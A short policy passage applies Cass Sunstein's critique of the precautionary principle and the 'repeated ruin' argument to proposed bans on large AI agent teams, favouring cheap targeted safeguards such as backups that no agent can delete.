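In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, because even doing nothing carries risks. Suppose a ban on large agent teams lowers the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points but delays medical research that would have lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic by 0.02 percentage points. The ban would then increase the total risk of catastrophe, though it would reduce that risk if the two numbers were swapped.

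The argument from repeated ruin has a similar weakness, since it assumes that learning doesn't reduce the risk fast enough to avoid eventual ruin. It is most convincing when the first failure would leave nobody able to learn from it. It also supports cheap, specific measures much better than broad bans. Keeping a backup where no agent can delete it costs little, and people can justify it without knowing how likely extreme failures are. Banning agent teams would also give up their benefits, and whether that is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody has measured.
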